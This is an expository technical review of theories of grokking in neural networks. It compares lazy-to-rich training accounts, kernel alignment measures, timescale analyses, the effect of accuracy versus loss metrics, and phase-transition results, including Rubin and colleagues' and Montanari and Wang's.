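The critical dimension nevertheless changed together on training and test examples. For the modular addition transformer, Chou and colleagues computed the correlation between successive changes in each measure on the two sets. When β exceeded 1, the correlation was negative for loss and accuracy but stayed near 1 for the critical dimension. A correlation ignores the size of the changes, so the early improvement could still have been much smaller on test examples than on training examples.

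### What the network learns first

The other half of their argument concerns the readout. The gradient of an output with respect to the readout weights is φ(x), so the readout's contribution to the NTK is

K_last(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′).

Chou and colleagues measure how well this last-layer kernel matches the labels, with a centred version of the kernel-task alignment that Kumar and colleagues apply to the full NTK. They also derive what the numerator of this ratio means. Suppose we freeze the encoder, reset the readout to zero and retrain it by gradient flow on squared error. For centred representations and labels, the loss first falls at the rate

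yᵀK_last y / n²,

summed over the classes. High alignment therefore means that a new readout would learn the labels quickly from the current representation.

In the fully connected network that learned permutations, alignment rose well above its test-example level on training examples. The gap peaked at about the time training accuracy reached its maximum, then shrank toward zero as the network grokked. Across all six cases, the average gap was typically largest on the plateau. It was much smaller in the comparison runs, but according to the table, these usually differed in several settings at once. Two of the transformer comparisons also used weaker weight decay.

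Chou and colleagues attribute the gap to a readout that learns in a direction biased toward the training set while the encoder improves more slowly. However, the alignment formula depends only on φ, not on the readout weights, so a gap between the two sets is a property of the encoder. A randomly initialized encoder does not depend on which examples are in the training set, so it should give both sets nearly equal alignment. A large gap can appear only if training has changed the encoder so that it groups the training examples by label before it groups new ones.

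On this reading, the result is stronger evidence against fixed features. It also means that part of the early "representation learning" is memorization within the encoder, which would explain why the critical dimension fell earlier on training examples than on test examples. A network can therefore be far from lazy on the plateau and still lack features that generalize.

### A different diagnosis for handwritten digits

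Chou and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the MNIST experiment in which Liu and colleagues delayed generalization by enlarging the initial weights. They trained the same kind of network on 1,000 images for 200,000 epochs, with all initial weights multiplied by 6, and test accuracy ended at around 80%.

They periodically froze the encoder and trained a new linear readout, called a linear probe, on the same 1,000 images with strong weight decay. The probe's accuracy measures how well a well-regularized readout could do with the current representation. On the plateau, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, so the network's readout was overfitting. Before the late rise, the probe's accuracy also fell and the critical dimension increased, so training was making the representation worse.

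When Chou and colleagues restored the ordinary initial scale and used 10,000 images, the delay, the damage and the excess overfitting all disappeared. They changed both settings at once, so we can't tell whether the large weights or the small dataset caused the damage. They also point out that a support vector machine, a standard linear or kernel classifier, can reach nearly 98% accuracy on MNIST. They don't say how many training images this takes, so the grokking network's lower accuracy may be partly due to its small training set.

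They call this case spurious grokking, because test accuracy rises late without the gradual improvement in features seen in the algorithmic tasks. Weight decay also probably didn't cause the rise. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.0002, the usual form of weight decay removes 0.00002% of the weights' length per step, or about 18% over the run's million steps, which is far too little to undo a sixfold enlargement.

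The diagnosis weakens one piece of evidence for the lazy-to-rich account. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay on MNIST by lowering the output scale α and took this as a sign that lazy training caused the delay. If a damaged representation and a poor readout also contributed to the delay in their run, the sweep shows that scale matters but doesn't establish that the network moved from fixed features to better ones. The early damage also conflicts with the account's prediction that features stay fixed at first, although the features in this run changed for the worse.

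### Transformers that leave their linear approximation early

Kumar and colleagues themselves supplied a counterexample, the transformer trained with AdamW, which soon diverged from its linear approximation but still grokked. Diverging doesn't always mean that the features have changed. Lyu and colleagues' analysis shows that in a homogeneous network with weight decay, the weights can shrink a long way while the NTK keeps its pattern of similarities. The linear approximation around the initial weights then becomes inaccurate even though the network still makes the same predictions as the kernel solution. This explanation fits the transformer poorly because weight decay alone would lower the weight norm, and Kumar and colleagues observe that the early divergence coincides with a large increase in the norm in Nanda and colleagues' run of the same model.

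Kumar and colleagues still regard laziness as relevant to the transformer, because changing α lengthened or removed its delay. Singh and colleagues dispute what this sweep measured. Kumar and colleagues' rule of dividing the learning rate by α² suits squared loss and plain gradient descent. But AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which cancels most of the effect of α. Dividing the learning rate by α² then changes the step size, and also the strength of weight decay, because common implementations multiply λ by the learning rate. At α = 0.15, where the transformer's delay vanished, the rule would make both about 44 times as large, and either increase alone speeds up grokking.

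Singh and colleagues repeated the sweep with the learning rate fixed at 0.001, which kept the early weight updates comparable across runs. The trend reversed, and networks with a larger α generalized sooner. They attribute this to the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, because a larger α makes those probabilities sharper.

The reversal is not a clean refutation either. Under AdamW, a step of fixed length moves the output by an amount proportional to α, so at a fixed learning rate the output of a high-α network also changes faster. Keeping its initial speed constant would require dividing the learning rate by α, as Chou and colleagues do, but that also changes the strength of weight decay. No choice of learning rate isolates laziness from the other settings unless the experimenter also adjusts λ, so the α sweep can't show that the transformer was lazy.

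Singh and colleagues also measured the features directly by computing the effective rank of the representation just before the final layer, which is approximately the number of directions with substantial variation. It changed continuously throughout training, even on examples the network had already fitted. Versions that generalized sooner also tended to compress their features sooner. They conclude that the transformer learns features richly from the start, and report that their findings also hold for transformers with three layers. A change in effective rank shows that the representation is changing, but there is no threshold that separates a lazy network from a rich one.

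### Restarting feature learning on the plateau

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, took a different approach and tried to switch feature learning on during the plateau. Their method relies on the effective learning rate, which compares the size of an update with the size of the weights. For adaptive optimizers it is

η / ‖w‖,

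where η is the ordinary learning rate. A step of a given length turns a short weight vector more than a long one. Weight decay therefore raises the effective learning rate when it shrinks the weights, which gives small weights a way to speed up generalization that doesn't depend on any favourable range of norms.

They trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the sums modulo 117 for a million steps. Nearly all the networks fitted the training data within about a thousand steps. In some runs they let the weight norm vary, and in others they periodically rescaled the weights to their initial norm. The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently, while the others needed strong weight decay to do the same. When the norm could vary, the learning rate affected grokking more than weight decay did.

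To see whether features were changing, Lyle and colleagues compared snapshots of the network at two times, measuring changes in the normalized similarities between examples at a given layer and in which rectified linear units were active. They then kept networks on the plateau with a learning rate too low for grokking, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps, before increasing it. Raising the rate to 0.01 clearly changed the activation patterns and led to grokking, while raising it to 0.001 did neither.

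Of these interventions, this one comes closest to separating fixed features from slow ones. It produces a plateau on which features barely move, and the plateau ends once they start moving, as the lazy-to-rich account describes. But the experimenters created the plateau by choosing a very low learning rate, so the result doesn't show that features stand still in an ordinary run. A higher learning rate also speeds up the readout and makes training less stable. The network at 0.001 may just have needed more time.

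Changing features also did not guarantee generalization. When Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm and kept the weights at their initial norm, the transformer failed to generalize even at high learning rates. LayerNorm made the inputs to attention so large that attention concentrated on a few positions and became hard to train, and the fixed weight norm kept the network from correcting this. Applying weight decay to LayerNorm's scale parameters restored generalization. A network may therefore keep replacing one set of poor features with another, which is consistent with the early changes on MNIST and with memorization in the encoder.

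### How much change a lazy network can undergo

Defenders of the lazy-to-rich account can reply that it never required features to stay completely fixed. Lyle and colleagues note that every finite-width network changes its features somewhat, and that only the size of the change matters in practice. Chou and colleagues criticize what they call a strict reading, in which representation learning begins only at the onset of grokking.

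Kumar and colleagues' own model doesn't fit this strict reading, because its features start to move before the fit is complete. Lyu and colleagues' theorems do predict that the pattern of similarities stays almost constant on the plateau, but only for very large initial weights. Chou and colleagues enlarged all the initial weights in only one of the runs they measured, the one on MNIST. Their results on algorithmic tasks therefore count against the idea that ordinary networks begin near the lazy limit, but don't contradict the theorems.

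Their measures also cover only part of the network. For a single output with readout weights w, the full NTK is

K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) + G(x, x′),

where G collects the gradients with respect to the encoder's weights. If G is much larger than the last-layer term, the representation can change a great deal while the full kernel hardly moves.

The model with two weights, f = ab, is an extreme case. The input weight a serves as the representation, and b is the output weight. With σ = 10, a starts at 0 and b at 20. To fit the label 1, a rises to about 0.05 while b stays almost the same. The last-layer term a² rises from 0 to 0.0025, while the full NTK, a² + b², starts at 400 and grows by about 0.001%. The model is therefore lazy by the standard definition, although a measure of its last hidden layer alone would show a complete change.

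The networks in *Two Speeds of Learning* start with random representations of 200 to 1,024 dimensions, which is much less extreme than starting with zero. Still, Chou and colleagues do not report how much of the full NTK the last layer contributes, and they leave analyzing the earlier layers to future work.

A measurement of the full kernel also suggests that features change before grokking begins. Chou and colleagues report that Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) compared NTK matrices from different epochs, using a distance that ignores the matrices' overall size, and found that it varied meaningfully before grokking began. Yet Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues titled their paper *Delays in Generalization Match Delayed Changes in Representational Geometry*, which links late generalization to a late change in features.

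If the reply allows any amount of early change, the account is hard to distinguish from the proposal that the network learns features slowly from the beginning. Chizat and colleagues' criterion is stricter, because it compares the fall in the loss with the change in the gradients ∇f. The share of the critical dimension's fall that comes before onset doesn't show whether the early change meets that criterion, because it compares early change with later change and not with the size of the initial gradients.

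## How abrupt the change is in training time

Lyu and colleagues describe the passage from the kernel solution to the minimum-norm solution as "provably sharp". Their theorem shows that the change is short relative to the training time before it, which is largely compatible with the evidence that features change gradually on the plateau.

### What the theorem establishes

Lyu and colleagues place the change in a window from (1 − c)(log σ)/λ to (1 + c)(log σ)/λ, where c can be any constant between 0 and 1. The window can therefore be narrow compared with the delay of about (log σ)/λ, but the theorem does not imply that the change is short in absolute terms.

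A smaller c also requires a larger σ before the result applies. The effective scale at the start of the window is σ^c, and the kernel solution is accurate only while the effective scale is large. For σ^c to be at least 10, σ must be at least 10^10 when c = 0.1 and at least 10^100 when c = 0.01.

For regression, Lyu and colleagues locate the start of the change more precisely than its end. The features stay close to their initial pattern until at least time (log σ + C)/λ, where the constant C does not depend on σ. The proof for the late phase needs a period of length c(log σ)/λ to guarantee one moment with a small gradient. The theorem therefore does not determine how the predictor moves inside the window.

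### The width in a small network

The diagonal network with two inputs fills this gap for one case. The following estimate is not in Lyu and colleagues' paper, but it follows directly from the formulas for that network. After the initial fit, its coefficients depend only on the effective scale a = σe^(−λt). Most of the change happens while a falls from 1 to 0.1. If the true rule is (1, 0), this stretch accounts for about nine tenths of the fall in test error. It lasts

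(log 10)/λ ≈ 2.3/λ,

whatever the value of σ. The plateau before it lasts (log σ)/λ.

| σ | Plateau | Change | Change as a share of both | Length of the change if λ = 1/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3/λ | 2.3/λ | 50% | 23 |
| 10⁴ | 9.2/λ | 2.3/λ | 20% | 23,000 |
| 10^10 | 23/λ | 2.3/λ | 9% | 23 billion |

The change takes up 1/(1 + log₁₀ σ) of the run, so its share shrinks only logarithmically as σ grows. Halving the share from 9% to 4.5% would require raising σ from 10^10 to about 10^21. At σ = 100, the largest value in Lyu and colleagues' runs on modular addition, the change takes a third of this small network's run.

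Raising σ shifts the whole test-error curve to a later time without changing its shape, because a equals e^(−(λt − log σ)). The last column of the table shows that if λ instead shrinks as a power of 1/σ, which the theorem allows, the change takes longer and longer in ordinary training time as σ grows, even though it becomes sharper relative to the plateau.

In gradient descent with learning rate η, a time of 1/λ corresponds to 1/(ηλ) steps. Pracher and colleagues point out that analyses of models with fixed features give the same scaling, so it isn't specific to feature learning. The scaling is also only approximate in practice. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fitted the time to generalization across 384 configurations of networks with two hidden layers and found it proportional to η^(−0.50)λ^(−0.64). On that fit, cutting λ tenfold makes generalization take about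 4.4 times as long, rather than ten times as long.

In their work on the norm-separation law, Truong and colleagues found a somewhat stronger dependence on λ for addition modulo 97. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the time to grok from 12,700 steps to 2,100, about sixfold rather than tenfold. Part of the gap arises because the weights had to shrink further in some runs than in others. After they corrected for this, the rescaled delay still fell from 625 to 434, although their formula predicts a constant. None of the networks grokked at λ = 0.01 or below, and only three of ten did at λ = 2. These experiments measured the delay rather than the width of the change, but they suggest that 2.3/λ is at best a rough guide outside the small network.

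### Two limits, one smooth and one with a step

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* analyses the limit where only λ goes to zero. In this limit, the slow movement along the set of exact fits, which can improve predictions on new data, is continuous in the rescaled time τ = λt. The limiting path jumps only at τ = 0, from the initial weights to the first exact fit, because the fast fitting phase takes no rescaled time.

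A step appears in the late change only when σ goes to infinity as well and the clock slows down further. Let

s = λt/(log σ).

The effective scale is then a = σ^(1−s). As σ grows, a goes to infinity for every s below 1 and to zero for every s above 1, so in the limit the predictor switches at s = 1. At σ = 100, a falls from 1 to 0.1 as s increases from 1 to 1.5, while at σ = 10^10 the same drop is complete by s = 1.1.

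Both descriptions are correct, and they describe the same motion in different units. The step becomes mathematically singular as the size of the initial weights goes to infinity, and a network with four weights is enough to produce it. This makes it a poor match for a phase transition in statistical physics, where the singularity comes from the combined behaviour of very many parts. Whether a singularity also appears as the amount of data or the size of the network grows is a separate question.

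### Drift without a barrier

Lyu and colleagues write that gradient flow "escapes" the kernel regime. In physics and chemistry, escape often means thermal activation, in which random motion eventually carries a system over an energy barrier it could not otherwise cross. The typical waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the temperature.

Gradient flow has no noise and cannot climb. If F is the training loss plus the weight penalty, then

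dF/dt = −‖∇F‖² ≤ 0,

so F falls or stays level at every moment. A path over a barrier would have to raise F on the way up. The kernel solution therefore isn't a valley that traps the network. The weights drift downhill the whole time, but for most of that time the drift shrinks them without altering the predictions.

The training loss alone can rise slightly. In the two-input network with σ = 100 and λ = 0.001, the training error is about 10⁻⁸ just after the network fits the training data and settles at 0.00025 once a is small. The penalty falls by far more than the loss rises, so F still decreases.

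Real training takes finite steps and often uses random batches of examples, so barrier crossing is possible. One way to detect it is to measure how much the timing varies between runs. If a network had the same small chance of escaping at every step, the standard deviation of the waiting time would be about as large as its mean. In the sweep by Truong and colleagues, the reported spread over ten seeds was 10–18% of the mean wherever all the networks grokked. Even if these figures are standard errors, the underlying spread would be about 31–56%. This regularity favours drift, although a barrier that shrinks steadily as the weights decay could also produce it.

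*How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes a thermodynamic explanation, in which the noise of stochastic gradient descent drives a random walk over the zero-loss solutions. The network starts in a narrow ravine and wanders into a wide valley, where the solutions generalize. All the solutions have the same loss, so the obstacle is entropic, in that few paths lead out of the ravine. A random walk takes time proportional to the square of the distance it covers. The paper infers that if the two phases cover similar distances, the number of steps to generalization should be the square of the number to memorization, and it cites 10³ steps for memorization and 10⁶ for generalization.

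That match rests on a single pair of numbers. Lyu and colleagues' modular addition network took about 10⁶ steps to fit its training data and 10⁷ to generalize, while their matrix model took about 10 steps to fit and 10⁶ to generalize. Both used plain gradient descent without random batches, so these results don't refute a theory of noisy training, but they show that long delays don't require the mechanism it proposes.

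There is also evidence against a bottleneck. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) recounts work by Zhang and colleagues, who compared grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. They found that the training loss falls steadily and that the number of states open to the network does not collapse between memorization and generalization. An entropic barrier would require such a collapse. The networks they trained with AdamW stayed among poorly generalizing solutions for a long time, even though better ones were reachable and more numerous.

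Noise-driven escape does occur in other models. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a linear network that gets stuck at the best rank-one fit. With few data points, the training error plateaus with the test error well above it, and both drop abruptly when noise frees the network. In the lazy-to-rich account, the network has already fitted its training data before the test error falls, so the training curve can be used to tell the two cases apart. The paper concludes that the word "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

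### Logarithmic time axes

Most plots of grokking use a logarithmic time axis, which makes late changes look faster than they are because each factor of ten takes up the same width. In the two-input network with σ = 100 and λ = 0.001, the main change runs from time 4,605 to time 6,908. That interval fills 23% of a linear axis from 0 to 10,000, but only about 4% of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000.

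In Power and colleagues' run on division, held-out accuracy rose between about step 100,000 and step 1,000,000. The rise covers one factor of ten on a logarithmic axis, but it took about 90% of the run's steps, so it looks much slower on a linear axis.

In a similar matrix experiment by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, the late change lasted from about 0.1/λ to 10/λ. The initial weights had ordinary size, so there was no long plateau on the slow timescale to make the change look short by comparison.

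Lyu and colleagues call the transition less sharp with label noise than with weight decay, where a small percentage increase in training time is enough to produce it. With label noise in place of weight decay and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the transition falls between about a million and a hundred million steps, assuming the constants in their result equal one. They describe this as sharp in logarithmic time.

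### Accuracy and loss

Measuring accuracy can make the change look further abrupt when many predicted labels flip at about the same time. Suppose that the correct output is initially 1 below the largest incorrect output on average, and that this margin rises at a constant rate from −1 to +1 over 10,000 steps. If the margins of the test examples are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy goes from 5% to 95% in about 1,650 steps. Accuracy rises this steeply because the examples have similar margins, even though the average margin improves at a constant rate.

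Kumar and colleagues plotted test accuracy and test loss for one of their runs on modular addition. Early in training, accuracy stayed at zero while the loss was already changing. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it couldn't show whether the early fit made predictions on new pairs worse. Both curves show the delay, but only the accuracy curve makes it look as if nothing happened until the delay ended.

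Regression has no natural measure of accuracy, so experimenters have to choose a tolerance θ and count a prediction as correct if it lies within θ of the label. The two-input network shows how much accuracy depends on this choice. The table again uses σ = 100, λ = 0.001 and the true rule (1, 0), with Gaussian test inputs, and every row comes from the same run.

| Time | Mean squared test error | Correct for θ = 0.5 | Correct for θ = 0.1 | Correct for θ = 0.01 |
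|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the fit | 0.200 | 74% | 18% | 2% |
| 4,605 | 0.194 | 74% | 18% | 2% |
| 6,908 | 0.012 | 100% | 65% | 7% |
| 9,210 | 0.0001 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 11,513 | 0.000001 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the strictest tolerance, accuracy is still only 7% after the test error has fallen by 94%. The apparent jump in accuracy comes thousands of time units after the main fall in the error. With the loosest tolerance, there is hardly a jump.

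The student–teacher task is a more serious case, since the choice of tolerance can make grokking appear or disappear. The training and test losses tracked each other throughout, so generalization wasn't late, and Kumar and colleagues call the effect a mirage. Their sweep over the output scale α on this task also used accuracy curves, with a tolerance of 0.001. It therefore provides little evidence about delayed generalization, even though they list the task among the settings where laziness controls grokking.

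They conclude that researchers should study loss because it guides training. They also argue that grokking in the loss implies grokking in accuracy, but not the reverse. However, loss is also an imperfect measure in classification, because cross-entropy depends on how large the outputs are and can rise on new data without any additional wrong answers.

In Lyu and colleagues' matrix model, the test loss itself dropped steeply late in training, though on a logarithmic time axis. Measuring accuracy instead of loss therefore does not explain every abrupt jump.

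Truong and colleagues, who also ran the experiments with constant norms, compared test accuracy with the slowly falling weight norm. In networks that learned addition modulo 59, the norm was 55.0 when test accuracy passed 80% and 54.2 when it passed 95%. Weight decay alone would produce this 1.5% change in about 15 steps at their settings. In the two-input network, the effective scale must fall tenfold for the predictor to complete most of its change. Accuracy in the larger network thus rises much faster than the norm falls. The steepness could come from many examples crossing the threshold together or from a representation that changes quickly near that norm, and we can't determine which from the norm alone.

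### Gradual generalization without weight decay

Weight decay strongly affects how abrupt the change is. When Lyu and colleagues trained a network on modular addition with cross-entropy and no weight decay, test accuracy rose only gradually between times 10^100 and 10^10,000. They kept the steps small enough to stay close to gradient flow, so that noise and instability could not act as hidden regularizers.

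The reason lies in the shape of the loss. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy further only by making its outputs larger, and the gradient shrinks exponentially as they grow. A single weight r with loss e^(−r) shows how slow this is. Gradient flow gives

dr/dt = e^(−r), so r = log(1 + t) if r starts at zero.

The weight reaches 7 at time 1,100 and 14 only at time 1.2 million. Doubling r roughly squares the time.

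In a linear classifier, the weights grow like log t in the direction that has the largest margin, while the part left in other directions by the early fit stays about the same size. This leftover part loses influence only because the rest outgrows it. Lyu and colleagues cite a result by Soudry and colleagues (2018) that the classifier approaches the maximum margin at a rate of order (log log t)/(log t). Ignoring constants, this expression is 0.19 at t = 10⁶, 0.024 at 10^100 and 0.0004 at 10^10,000. Weight decay removes the leftover part directly, at the exponential rate e^(−λt).

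The same growth law gives a rough idea of how long a network with large initial weights would remain lazy. While it is lazy, its weights have turned away from their initial direction by about (log t)/σ^q, since its outputs are of order log t and the initialization amplifies small turns by σ^q. The linear approximation fails when this ratio is of order one, at

t ≈ e^(σ^q).

For a two-layer network with σ = 10, that is about 10^43, compared with a plateau of 2,300 for λ = 0.001. This estimate ignores the network's width and other constants, so it can't predict the time in Lyu and colleagues' run, but it does explain why the change is gradual even on a logarithmic axis. The turn grows in proportion to log t, so t must be raised to the tenth power to make the turn ten times as large. In the modular addition run, the rise in accuracy would fill 99% of a logarithmic time axis that ended at 10^10,000,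 and Lyu and colleagues had to take the logarithm of time twice to plot it.

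## Thresholds in the amount of data

Kumar and colleagues estimated that a network with fixed features needs on the order of d² examples to learn their quadratic target, while one that adapts its features needs on the order of d. These estimates don't show whether feature learning becomes possible gradually as the number of examples n grows, or at a definite value of n/d. A definite value would mean a phase transition in the strict sense, because as n and d went to infinity together, the chance of finding the features would jump at that value.

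### A first-order transition at equilibrium

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, predict such a jump for networks that train with noise. Each step of their training, known as Langevin dynamics, follows the gradient, applies weight decay and adds a small random change to the weights. After long enough, the weights no longer depend on where they started. They keep moving, but they follow a fixed probability distribution, the equilibrium distribution, which gives more probability to weights with low loss and small norm. Bayesian inference gives the same distribution if the weights have a Gaussian prior and the labels contain noise of some variance T. (The paper writes σ² for T.)

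The theory covers two tasks. In one, the inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers with variance one, and the label is

y = z − 0.3(z³ − 3z), with z = w\*·x,

where w\* is a hidden direction of length one. The network adds up N neurons, each of which applies an S-shaped function to w·x. The other task is addition modulo a prime p, with neurons that square their inputs.

In a wide network with small output weights, the neurons are nearly independent of one another at equilibrium. Let Δ(x) be the difference between the label and the network's average output. For the first task, a neuron with activation φ has weights w with probability proportional to e^(−S(w)), where

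S(w) = d‖w‖²/(2v) − (V/(2NT²)) [Σᵢ Δ(xᵢ)φ(w·xᵢ)]².

The constants v/d and V/N are the variances that the input and output weights would have without data. The first term makes large weights less probable. The second term makes weights more probable if the neuron's response matches the network's remaining errors.

The average over this distribution gives a kernel,

Q(x, x′) = V⟨φ(w·x)φ(w·x′)⟩,

and kernel regression with Q gives the average output on the training set, f̄ = Q(Q + T·I)⁻¹y. The output determines the errors Δ, the errors determine the distribution of w, and that distribution determines Q. All three equations therefore have to hold at once. Q is a last-layer kernel, like the one measured in *Two Speeds of Learning*, and not the full NTK.

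Modular addition shows most clearly why the change is abrupt. A Fourier transform splits S into separate pieces, one for each frequency. For a neuron with amplitude r at some frequency in both of its inputs, the piece is

S = p[r² − uq²r⁴ + (γ/3)r⁶].

Here q is the share of the target that the network has not yet learned, and u = 2Vp²/(NT²) grows as the noise falls. The last term comes from a penalty that Rubin and colleagues add to keep the weights bounded.

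The data do not affect the r² term, so r = 0 is always a minimum of S. As u grows, a second minimum forms some distance away, and it becomes as deep as the first when uq² = √(4γ/3). Because p multiplies S, even a small difference in depth puts nearly all the probability on the deeper minimum when p is large. A neuron therefore has either almost no amplitude at a frequency or a substantial one. Physicists call a switch between separate minima a first-order transition, and the standard example is the condensation of water vapour.

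The neurons don't all switch at the same value of u. Once some of them have acquired the frequency, q falls, which makes the second minimum shallower again. The share of specialized neurons adjusts so that the two minima stay level, much as droplets form in a vapour only until the pressure drops. Rubin and colleagues distinguish three phases:

| Phase | State of the neurons |
|---|---|
| Gaussian feature learning | All fluctuate around zero, though the kernel already shifts smoothly toward the target |
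| First Gaussian-mixture phase | Specialized and unspecialized neurons coexist |
| Second Gaussian-mixture phase | All are specialized |

For p = 401 and N = 1,000, they calculate that the mixed phase begins when the noise T falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, q drops from 1 to about 0.7. The formula above gives a similar figure of about 0.77, because uq² has to stay constant while u grows as 1/T², so q must fall in proportion to T. The network's average output thus changes continuously, with a kink at each boundary, even though the weights of individual neurons jump.

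The calculation also explains why a kernel with fixed features does badly on modular addition. Before the transition, Q has the same eigenvalue for all (p − 1)² functions that combine a nonzero frequency in each input. Kernel regression can't single out the few that the correct answer depends on, so it needs on the order of p² examples, which is essentially the whole addition table.

However, Rubin and colleagues' theory of modular addition assumes that the network is trained on the whole table, so there are no unseen sums to generalize to. For the cubic target, they replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which, as they acknowledge, removes the gap between training and test error. They therefore calculate a transition in features and rely on experiments to connect it to delayed generalization.

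### What Rubin and colleagues varied

For the cubic target, the order parameter is a neuron's overlap with the hidden direction, w·w\*. The combination that controls the transition is

u = n²V/(T²dN).

Below u ≈ 30.2, the neurons cluster around zero overlap. At that value, equally deep minima appear near +1 and −1.

The main experiments varied the noise T between 0.1 and 0.3. In the theory, this has the same effect as varying the amount of data, because only the ratio n/T matters. Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks for 360,000 epochs at four sizes, with d between about 53 and 212. As the size grew, a sharp change developed near T = 0.18. At the reference size, with N = 700, d = 150 and n = 3,000, the formula gives u = 30.2 at that noise level, so the transition occurs close to where the theory predicts.

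The networks began to learn the cubic part of the target from 3,000 examples, whereas an infinitely wide network, which acts as a fixed kernel, would need about half a million. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that a number of examples proportional to d is enough. Their experiments don't test this, because they increased the number of examples in proportion to d².

A separate experiment varied the width instead, using only 600 examples so that training and test loss could differ. In networks with 2,800 neurons, the distribution of overlaps had a single peak at zero. Side peaks appeared at 1,400 neurons and were larger at 700. The test loss of the narrowest networks stayed flat for a long time during their seven million epochs of training, then dropped sharply. In the theory, wider networks are lazier because u falls as N rises, so a network twice as wide needs about 1.4 times as many examples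 to reach the same u.

An equilibrium result compares the probabilities of different weights after unlimited training. It does not describe the path to them, so it cannot by itself predict when that drop occurs. This omission is serious for first-order transitions because a network can remain near one minimum long after another has become more probable, just as water can remain liquid below its freezing point. The waiting time depends on the barrier between the minima, on the noise, and on how the errors Δ change during training, because these errors alter the shape of S.

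The equilibrium distribution also does not depend on the initial weights or their scale σ, whereas in the lazy-to-rich account σ is one of the main factors controlling the delay. The theory can therefore show that specialized neurons are stable, but not that a network starts out lazy.

### A threshold for gradient descent

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study ordinary gradient descent, with no added noise and no weight decay. They let n and d go to infinity at a fixed ratio δ = n/d, and train only the first layer of a two-layer network. The labels depend on a fixed number of hidden directions. Their main example is phase retrieval, where

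y = (θ\*·x)²

for a single hidden direction θ\*. This is almost the same target as in Kumar and colleagues' model.

A hidden direction is easy if some function of the label is correlated with the input's position along it, and hard otherwise. If a direction is easy, the average of the inputs weighted by that function points along it. A gradient is also a weighted average of inputs, so a few gradient steps are enough to find the direction. In phase retrieval, x and −x have the same label, so every average weighted by a function of the label vanishes in the limit of unlimited data, and the hidden direction θ\* is hard.

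Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of steps, the overlap between the weights and a hard direction goes to zero as d goes to infinity. The weights still change during these steps. Gradient descent reuses the same examples, so it fits some of their random variation, and the training loss falls while the test loss does not. Montanari and Wang call this overfitting at times of order 1, meaning within a number of steps that does not grow with d.

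Since the gradient contains no usable information about θ\*, learning has to come from the curvature of the loss. For a single neuron with weights θ, activation φ and loss ℓ, the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is

H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, with gᵢ = ℓ″φ′(θ·xᵢ)² + ℓ′φ″(θ·xᵢ),

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are derivatives with respect to the output. Along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, the loss curves downward, so a small displacement grows with each step.

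With unlimited data, the curvature in an ordinary direction is the average of G, where G is a typical value of gᵢ. The curvature along θ\* is the average of GZ², where Z is θ\*·x. The two differ because gᵢ depends on the label, which depends on Z. The same effect occurs in Kumar and colleagues' model, where the matrix Σ r xxᵀ stretched each neuron three times as fast along the hidden direction as along the others.

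With limited data, random variation spreads the ordinary eigenvalues over a band, and the band widens as δ falls. The Hessian reveals the hidden direction only if the corresponding eigenvalue lies outside the band. Montanari and Wang show that such an isolated eigenvalue h must satisfy

h = E[GZ² / (1 + G·R(h)/δ)],

where E denotes an average over the data and R(h) is the average of 1/(h′ − h) over the eigenvalues h′ in the band. When δ is very large, the equation reduces to h = E[GZ²], as in the case of unlimited data. The threshold after t steps is the smallest δ at which the equation has a solution below both zero and the lower edge of the band. Below the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors has any overlap with θ\* in the limit. Above it, one does.

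The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition in random matrix theory is a long-known transition of this kind. The new difficulty is that θ, and therefore every gᵢ, depends on the same data as the xᵢ. Montanari and Wang prove that after a fixed number of steps this dependence amounts to a fixed-rank correction, which can add isolated eigenvalues but leaves the band unchanged.

The threshold rises while the neuron overfits:

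| Activation | At the start | After 10 steps | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU, a smooth relative of the rectified linear unit | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 |
| 9(1 − e^(−z²/9)), nearly quadratic for small z | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

After the early fit, a GeLU neuron thus needs about 40% more data before the hidden direction appears in the Hessian. This threshold comes from the training procedure, since the task can be solved with far less data. The best spectral method, which uses the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the data, works once δ reaches 0.5. When Montanari and Wang started the neuron from that method's output, it succeeded with about a fifth of the data that a random start required.

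A short estimate explains why feature learning takes a time of order log d. A random initial direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with θ\*. If the isolated eigenvalue is −|h| and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the component along its eigenvector by 1 + η|h|. For small η|h|, growth from 1/√d to order one takes about

(log d)/(2η|h|)

steps. As δ falls toward the threshold, the gap between the isolated eigenvalue and the rest of the spectrum closes, so learning takes longer.

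Montanari and Wang prove the threshold for the Hessian, but not that gradient descent follows the eigenvector afterwards. Their theorems cover a fixed number of steps, and taking the limit of long training requires assuming that the limiting process converges. Montanari and Wang describe the link to learning over log d steps as a hypothesis that simulations support.

### Runs on either side of the threshold

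For a GeLU neuron on phase retrieval, the predicted threshold is about 6.0. Montanari and Wang trained such a neuron at d = 5,000 with four amounts of data:

| δ | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 | The overlap with θ\* stays near zero |
| 10 | 50,000 | The test loss falls late, at around step 300 |
| 15 | 75,000 | The test loss falls late, at around step 100 |
| 50 | 250,000 | The neuron learns quickly, with hardly any gap between training and test loss |

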